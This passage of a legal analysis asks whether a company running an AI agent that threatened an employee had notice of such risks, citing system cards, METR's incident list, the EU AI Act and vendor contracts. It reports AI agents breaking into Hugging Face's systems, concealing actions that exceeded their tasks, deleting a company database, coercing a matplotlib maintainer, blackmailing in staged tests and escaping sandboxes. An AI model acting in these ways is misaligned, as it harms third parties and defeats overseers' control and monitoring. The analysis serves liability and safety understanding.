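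A reduction of that size would matter a lot in a negligence case. In the earlier invented example, it would cut the expected loss from $1,000 a year to $10, too little to justify even the $500 limit on M's access. But OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, not threats to people. The freight company also bought access to a model and wrote its own instructions, so it may have had nothing like ChatGPT's protections around M.

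The employee can reply that in each incident the developer was also the operator. It chose the task, set the permissions and decided how closely to watch. Much of what OpenAI says went wrong was a failure of operation. Its monitors for the agents' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the unapproved channel, but the warning didn't reach the people who later handled the security response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs. If a developer with its own security staff can miss what its unmonitored agents are doing, a haulier has reason to monitor its agent too.

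Anthropic's incidents are slightly harder for the freight company to dismiss, because the Claude models had their normal safety training, though they lacked the usual filters and monitoring. The training didn't reliably keep a model within its task, at least when the task was hacking and the model had been told the setting was fictional.

These incidents count as notice only if they happened before M's threat. If M sent the threat in the autumn of 2026, the company can no longer say that agents defy their operators only in research papers.

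By then the warnings had also reached people who don't read research. On 25 November 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown told corporate users in *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* that the risk had moved from bad text to "destructive real-world actions". Its examples include an agent that hacks competitors or customers while doing market research, and a customer support agent that offers concessions beyond its authority. The firm wrote about agents in general and named no model. A transport company's lawyers could easily have passed such a note to their client.

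### Misconduct outside the hacking tests

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the frontier-model evaluator METR, covers a wider range of work. It collects cases in which an agent knowingly took steps clearly against its user's intention. The list had 44 cases by mid-2026 and leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. It is therefore a partial answer to Summerfield and colleagues, although METR picked the most interesting cases and can't say how often such behaviour occurs.

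Eighteen of the 44 incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating and listed only the most notable. Another 24 incidents come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened during real use. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to hide what it had done. In five, the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

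No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. That conclusion is useful to operators, but it counts against any that did no monitoring. It also covers only the incidents that somebody noticed, and METR warns that companies may have missed worse ones or kept them private.

The list is less useful for judging whether findings carry over between developers. Twenty-one of the 24 public incidents come from Anthropic's system cards and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. Those numbers reflect which companies publish such incidents, and they provide almost no evidence about a model like M.

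Two cases from ordinary use are closer to the freight office's situation, because people outside the big laboratories were running the agents. In the first, which Yao discusses, an agent made a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program people use to run their own agents. In the second, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. The PocketOS case shows the damage an agent with broad permissions can do, and a company could learn this from it without believing that agents blackmail anyone.

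### From hacking to blackmail

None of these incidents involved a threat to expose someone's secrets, so whether they gave notice of M's conduct depends on how broadly one describes them. Described broadly, they resemble M's conduct, because in every case an agent exceeded its authority while pursuing a goal.

For proximate cause, that description is probably too broad. A court asking whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk would be comparing a break-in at a computer company with a menacing email to an employee. Lawyers who spoke to The Indian Express made a narrower claim, about hacking alone. They said that if hacking by agents becomes more frequent, it could become easier to argue that "such breaches" were foreseeable.

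OpenAI's account contains some evidence that agents willing to attack machines may hesitate to try to influence people. During the attack, one agent proposed sending a polite email to ask a dataset's owner for access, and flagged the ethical concern. Another told it not to write to a real person without explicit consent. The group was already breaking into a company's servers at that point. This is a single exchange, so it is only weak evidence.

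The cases can be compared on the features that matter most to the employee:

| Evidence | Real harm | Ordinary use | Pressure on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests of 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes | No | No |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | Yes | No | No |
| PocketOS database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

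The attack on the maintainer is the employee's best real-world example. The agent attacked the reputation of the person who stood in its way, as M did. It published the attack without threatening him first, so this isn't quite blackmail, but few juries would find the difference important. A single incident is also weak evidence of how often agents do this.

The claimant can combine the two kinds of evidence. The 2025 tests closely matched her injury but left open whether agents would behave that way in real use. The 2026 incidents make it harder to dismiss those tests as artificial, because agents overrode their operators' limits without a scenario written to tempt them. Still, neither kind of evidence completely fills the gap in the other. A defence lawyer would argue that real hacking and fictional blackmail do not together show that her injury was foreseeable.

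A court could avoid much of this argument by asking what precautions each warning called for. Reports of hacking would lead a careful operator to cut off an agent's access to outside systems, which wouldn't have helped the employee, since M used a mailbox it was allowed to read. The same reports would also lead the operator to keep logs, watch for odd behaviour and stop the agent from taking serious actions on its own, and those measures might well have caught M's email. But the employee would still have to meet the stricter test for proximate cause, and the blackmail tests remain more useful to her there than any of the break-ins.

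### What the suits, the inquiry and the bill say about knowledge

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission entered Hugging Face's systems or caused others to, in breach of California's computer crime law. Hugging Face isn't a party. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. It wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from third-party systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

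LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted by themselves. The section removes that defence, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. LASST could try to prove knowledge with its allegation that OpenAI disabled safeguards and supervised the agents carelessly, or with the signs that staff saw in May. But carelessness doesn't establish knowledge, and a court might find that the staff didn't understand the signs. The main federal anti-hacking law raises a similar problem because it requires intent. According to law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

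LASST's complaint describes OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer of the agents, so a ruling could be relevant to operators. But it would concern an operator that had trained the model itself and whose staff had already watched it misbehave. Such a ruling would be consistent with model-specific notice, and the freight company could easily distinguish it.

Florida's case has less to do with operators. The Florida Attorney General filed a complaint on 1 June that seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. On 28 September the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against developing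 new models without independent safeguards, citing the Hugging Face attack. He says in the motion that the defendants "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works".

An operator could use that last allegation to argue that a customer can hardly be expected to know how a model works if its developer doesn't fully know. This is close to Rane's argument for leaving foresight to developers. The operator's opponent would answer that a business has been warned if it was told that its supplier doesn't understand the product. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no decision on the motion and no ruling on LASST's claims.

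The Federal Trade Commission is also looking into AI developers, but its inquiry has produced no public finding about what any company knew. The agency's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could also apply to companies that use AI, as Rieke told the panel that Keith covered.

Only the AI Agent Accountability Act addresses operators by name. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, and it was still a bill when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it has different tests of knowledge for developers and operators. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable safeguards. "Had reason to know" is constructive notice. Because the test concerns capability, a developer couldn't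 avoid liability by showing that its agent had no propensity to hack.

An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. It isn't clear from that summary what the operator must know. If "knowingly" covers only the running of the agent, almost every operator meets the test. If it also covers the agent's recklessness, an operator would be liable only if it had something close to actual notice, which a study of other companies' models would rarely provide. Hawley's description leans towards the second reading. He said that users would face criminal liability if they knowingly deployed an agent and allowed it to commit crimes, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On either reading, the bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help an employee whom an agent threatened by email.

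## What a vendor's silence means, and which operators are expected to know

M's system card does not mention coercion, and the freight company would like a court to treat that as reassurance. It would be reassuring only if the company knew why the vendor left the subject out. The vendor may never have tested M for it, may have tested and found nothing, may have found something and kept the result private, or may have thought the subject outside the card's scope.

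### Four reasons for a gap in a system card

If the vendor never tested M, the card is not evidence about M either way. The company then has only what it should have known about frontier models in general, but that was enough to justify at least the cheap precautions.

A clean test result would justify a lower estimate of how often M acts harmfully under pressure. But vendors like to publicise good results, as Anthropic did when its newer models stopped blackmailing anyone, so a card that omits the subject is a reason to doubt that such a result exists.

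If the vendor saw threats and withheld the result, it had actual notice of the danger, and a jury would probably assign it most of the blame. An operator that knew of the result would keep M away from private mail or not use M at all. Nobody can blame the freight company for failing to read an unpublished report, but a court that applied inquiry notice could blame it for not asking the vendor. Vendors may also withhold results for innocent reasons, such as doubts about whether the test worked.

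An operator can sometimes tell which risks a system card leaves out, because the card usually lists the ones it covers. Many cards concentrate on catastrophes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses the risk of "catastrophic harm" from misalignment as low. A threat to one employee isn't a catastrophe in that sense, so a vendor could honestly make the same assessment of M while expecting an occasional threat. Such assessments also go out of date. Anthropic had previously assessed the risk as very low, and raised its assessment because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that came to light in the summer.

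How far a gap should change an operator's estimate depends on what the vendor would have done with bad news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is equally likely to be prone to blackmail or not. Its vendor tests half its models, and publishes 80 per cent of clean results but only 20 per cent of bad ones. The chance of finding nothing in the card is then

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 if M is safe

1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 if M is prone to blackmail

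so the chance that M is prone to blackmail, given a card without a word on the subject, is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The gap has made M look slightly worse. If the vendor instead published every bad result and only 20 per cent of clean ones, the same calculation would give about 36 per cent, and the freight company could be somewhat reassured. Anthropic disclosed the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, so a gap in one of its later cards would be mildly reassuring. The freight company knew of no similar disclosure by M's developer.

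### What developers reported

An operator choosing an agent in the autumn of 2025 could have compared several developers' own documents. They covered very different things.

| Developer | Document from 2025 | Tests closest to agentic misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 system card | Blackmail in a staged office |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 system card | Deceptive actions, partly tested by Apollo Research |
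| Google | Gemini 2.5 technical report | Whether the model could act by stealth and understand its own situation |
| xAI | Grok 4 model card | Lying under pressure |
| Meta | Llama 4 model card | Help with cyber attacks; otherwise weapons and child safety |
| DeepSeek | Safety report on DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful answers and attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 technical report | Harmful answers and attempts to bypass safeguards |

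A buyer of Kimi K2 would have learned whether it answered dangerous questions, but not whether it would threaten someone while answering the company's mail. Google's tests came closer to addressing that second question, but they measured whether a model could act by stealth, and a model that can may never do so. The freight company would have needed some expertise to notice either limitation.

Anthropic has since widened its tests. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers "sabotage capability, evaluation awareness" and reward hacking, according to the abstract. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compares rates of what it calls "self-initiated risky behavior", which is close to what this report calls agentic misbehaviour.

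A vendor can test a model extensively and still leave buyers unsure how it will behave, as Anthropic's newest flagship, Claude Mythos 5.2, shows. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine a model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

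Outside testing adds some assurance if the testers had the same model as the customers. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. The commentator thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version that was better at AI research than the released one when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

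A vendor can also publish a standard for how its model should behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini when Lynch and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2026. Without such a standard, a customer who sees odd behaviour has more trouble showing that it departs from what the vendor promised.

### Two indexes of what companies disclose

The freight company's vendor was fairly typical. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It recorded 45 items about each, eight of them on safety. The information came from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from testing the agents.

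The *2025 AI Agent Index* covered eight safety items for each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information on testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents each had information on one. Products sold to businesses lacked information on 66 per cent of their safety items, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

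Those counts weaken any inference from M's card. When most vendors disclose nothing, a buyer can't treat a missing disclosure as a sign that a product is unusually safe or dangerous.

The index also shows why an operator usually can't find out the reason for a gap. In its entries, "None" means that something was confirmed not to exist, while "None found" means only that no information was found. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments. A paying customer has more influence with a vendor than a researcher does, but a small haulier may not have much more.

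In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, the index's lead author, described general safety frameworks that "sound reassuring" but come with little evidence. A vendor may have such a framework and still have published nothing about how its agent behaves with a company's email.

The other index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rates 13 companies on general openness using 100 indicators, many of which concern matters such as training data. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had made some indicators stricter. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The scores are based on models from the same generation as those in the blackmail studies, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and o3.

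Companies that release their models' weights scored better on average, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were all in the bottom half. The freight company could download such a model and still learn nothing about how its developer had tested it. A high score is also limited evidence about a company's agents. IBM came first by a wide margin, yet its watsonx Orchestrate was one of four products in the agent index with no documented way to stop an agent that runs by itself.

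### Instructions for use under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act would make some of these gaps unlawful. It divides duties between the provider of a high-risk system, who puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it at work. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, monitoring workers' performance and judging whether someone can have a loan.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, its limitations, the human oversight it needs, and any "known or foreseeable circumstance" of use that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. After the 2025 studies, the provider of a high-risk agent would have trouble arguing that it could leave out threats to employees because they were unforeseeable.

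Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for using the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A company that did all this could fairly argue that it had done what the law requires, and that the provider was responsible for any fault the instructions didn't mention.

That argument would have limits, because Article 26 leaves a deployer's other legal duties in place, including its duty of care under national law. A deployer must also act on what it learns elsewhere. If it has "reason to consider" that following the instructions may create a serious enough risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A company that had watched its agent draft a threatening email couldn't keep using it just because the instructions didn't mention blackmail. The Act doesn't resolve whether newspaper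 reports about other companies' models would also count as a reason, which is the same dispute about notice.

These duties are not yet in force, because in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. They probably wouldn't cover M anyway, because answering customers and booking collections aren't on the high-risk list. The rules could apply if the company also used M to rate its drivers, and it might then have to meet a provider's duties as well.

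Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build systems on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limitations. A European haulier that connected M to its own mailboxes might qualify as such a business, and would then have a legal basis for asking its vendor about gaps in the card. If it never asked, its right to ask would count against it in an argument about inquiry notice.

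### What the contract says about blame

Vendors' contracts tend to be less reassuring to customers than their system cards. Dickinson Wright told clients in November 2026 that one of the biggest builders of agents had updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

Open-weight models come with similar terms. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, one of the models in *Agentic Misalignment*, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies the work "as is" and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" it. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence also disclaims every warranty and excludes the authors' liability. Both are standard software licences written long before any research on blackmail by AI, so their disclaimers are not warnings about it.

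The employee never agreed to any of these terms, so they don't prevent her from suing M's developer. They mainly affect how the two companies divide the cost. If the contract also requires the company to reimburse the developer for such claims, the developer may try to recover its share of her loss, $400,000 in the earlier example. Many American courts would look for very clear wording before letting the developer pass on the cost of its own carelessness.

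The terms are also weak evidence of notice. A company that accepted sole responsibility for M's mistakes can't easily claim that it left M's behaviour to the vendor. But almost every business accepts such clauses unread, and a general disclaimer covers everything from a misspelt address to blackmail. A jury would learn more from what the company had heard about agents by the time it signed.

### How the findings reached businesses

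In February 2025 OWASP, a nonprofit whose lists of software weaknesses many security teams use, included "misaligned and deceptive behaviors" in a guide to threats from AI agents. A security specialist could have read about this category of threat four months before *Agentic Misalignment* provided the best-known example of it.

After June 2025, the findings spread well beyond specialists. News sites in Ghana and Turkey covered them or related shutdown tests, and The Jerusalem Post later reported the blackmail and Anthropic's changes to its training. An office manager might easily have seen one of these stories, but may not have thought a headline about a fictional executive's affair was relevant to booking lorries.

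On 18 August 2025 the law firm DLA Piper told businesses in *Agentic misalignment* that every model in the study had shown some form of the behaviour, and it described agents as a source of "potential liability" for those who deploy them. The firm traced the blackmail to the text that models learn from, as Anthropic's researchers later did, and concluded that no instruction can be an absolute rule. This explanation applied to the whole class of products. The firm also repeated most of the study's recommendations to operators and added testing before and after deployment.

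That alert is very useful to the employee because DLA Piper published it within two months of the study, addressed it to companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and drew the same inference as the argument for class-wide notice. The firm was a little too confident in writing that models "consistently chose harmful actions" when they had no ethical option, since Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed in only 12 per cent of runs. The alert shows that careful professionals, reading the study at the time, took it as a warning to operators in general, but it isn't further evidence about M.

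In 2026 businesses also began to hear about the gaps in vendors' documents. In January Singapore's government published a framework for agents that advises organisations to limit what agents can reach and to hold particular people accountable for them. On 20 February Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reported the agent index's main counts to general readers. Four days later Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported them to online retailers and warned about agents that influence prices, orders and dealings with customers. An online retailer who bought an agent that spring had much less excuse for assuming that missing safety information meant the agent was safe.

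None of these channels reaches everyone. Large companies receive law firm alerts and security staff read OWASP, but a haulier with twelve lorries may see neither. Constructive notice depends on what a reasonable business of that kind would follow, so the employee's lawyer would benefit from searching haulage trade magazines.

### A bank, a small firm and a private user

A bank would have the weakest excuse for not knowing. Its security team's job includes following warnings like OWASP's, and its lawyers probably receive alerts like DLA Piper's. Under the American *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a court considers any knowledge or skill a defendant has beyond the ordinary when deciding whether it took reasonable care. Banks are also used to examining products they buy. In 2011 American regulators told them to validate vendors' models even when the vendor kept the design secret. They wrote that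 guidance for models such as credit scores, so it applies to an email agent only by analogy.

For a bank, then, a gap in a system card would be a reason to inquire further. The bank could ask for unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement, run its own trial, and refuse to buy if the vendor wouldn't cooperate. But it may have difficulty finding all its agents. Dickinson Wright points out that employees sometimes start agents without the IT or legal department knowing. Even an expert security team can't protect anyone from an agent it doesn't know about, though a court might ask why the bank let staff connect one to its systems.

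A small firm that buys a packaged product may not know which model the product uses. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates, chooses among OpenAI's models automatically. HubSpot reports security testing by an outside company but publishes neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues write that the business using such a product "cannot inspect underlying model behavior". The business may also not notice when the model changes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts eight models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba from 9 to 18 November 2026.

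Not knowing which model its product uses weakens a firm's defence that notice must concern the model in use, even though the firm could say it had learned nothing about its own product from any study. Nearly all the agents in the index run mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and *Agentic Misalignment* found blackmail in all three families. The firm has no basis for assuming that its model belongs to an untested family. If its product is like those in the index, the model is much more likely to belong to a tested one.

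The firm's better defence is that the platform knew which model it had chosen and was much better placed to ask about it. A small customer can reasonably leave that choice to the platform, but it can't as easily deny responsibility for the settings it controls. By default, Breeze requires a person to approve actions, but customers can set up agents that run in the background without approval. A florist that kept the default and missed one bad message would have a good answer to a negligence claim, but one that turned approval off to save time would be in much the same position as the freight company, though it uses a less technical product.

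The law expects the least of private users. The AI Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer, and a court is unlikely to expect someone planning a holiday to read system cards. Makers of consumer agents more often build in limits, while business platforms tend to offer optional guardrails. But some consumer products give users little control. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, carries out a task without pausing for approval, and the user can't easily intervene before it finishes. If Comet did something harmful during an ordinary booking, it would be hard to say what the user should have done differently.

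A hobbyist who installs an agent with access to email, files and a public account and leaves it running overnight is less sympathetic. Such a hobbyist has made most of the choices a business operator makes. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer in an article ran on software of this kind. Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt "to coerce him into reversing the decision" to reject the agent's code. Since that attack, hobbyists who follow news about these tools have also had a published example of what can go wrong.

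The freight company has less expertise than the bank but made more of the decisions than the florist did. It chose M by name, wrote M's instructions and connected the mailboxes itself, so it knew whose card to read and who to ask about the gap. A court could reasonably expect the company to have asked, even if not to have designed a good test.
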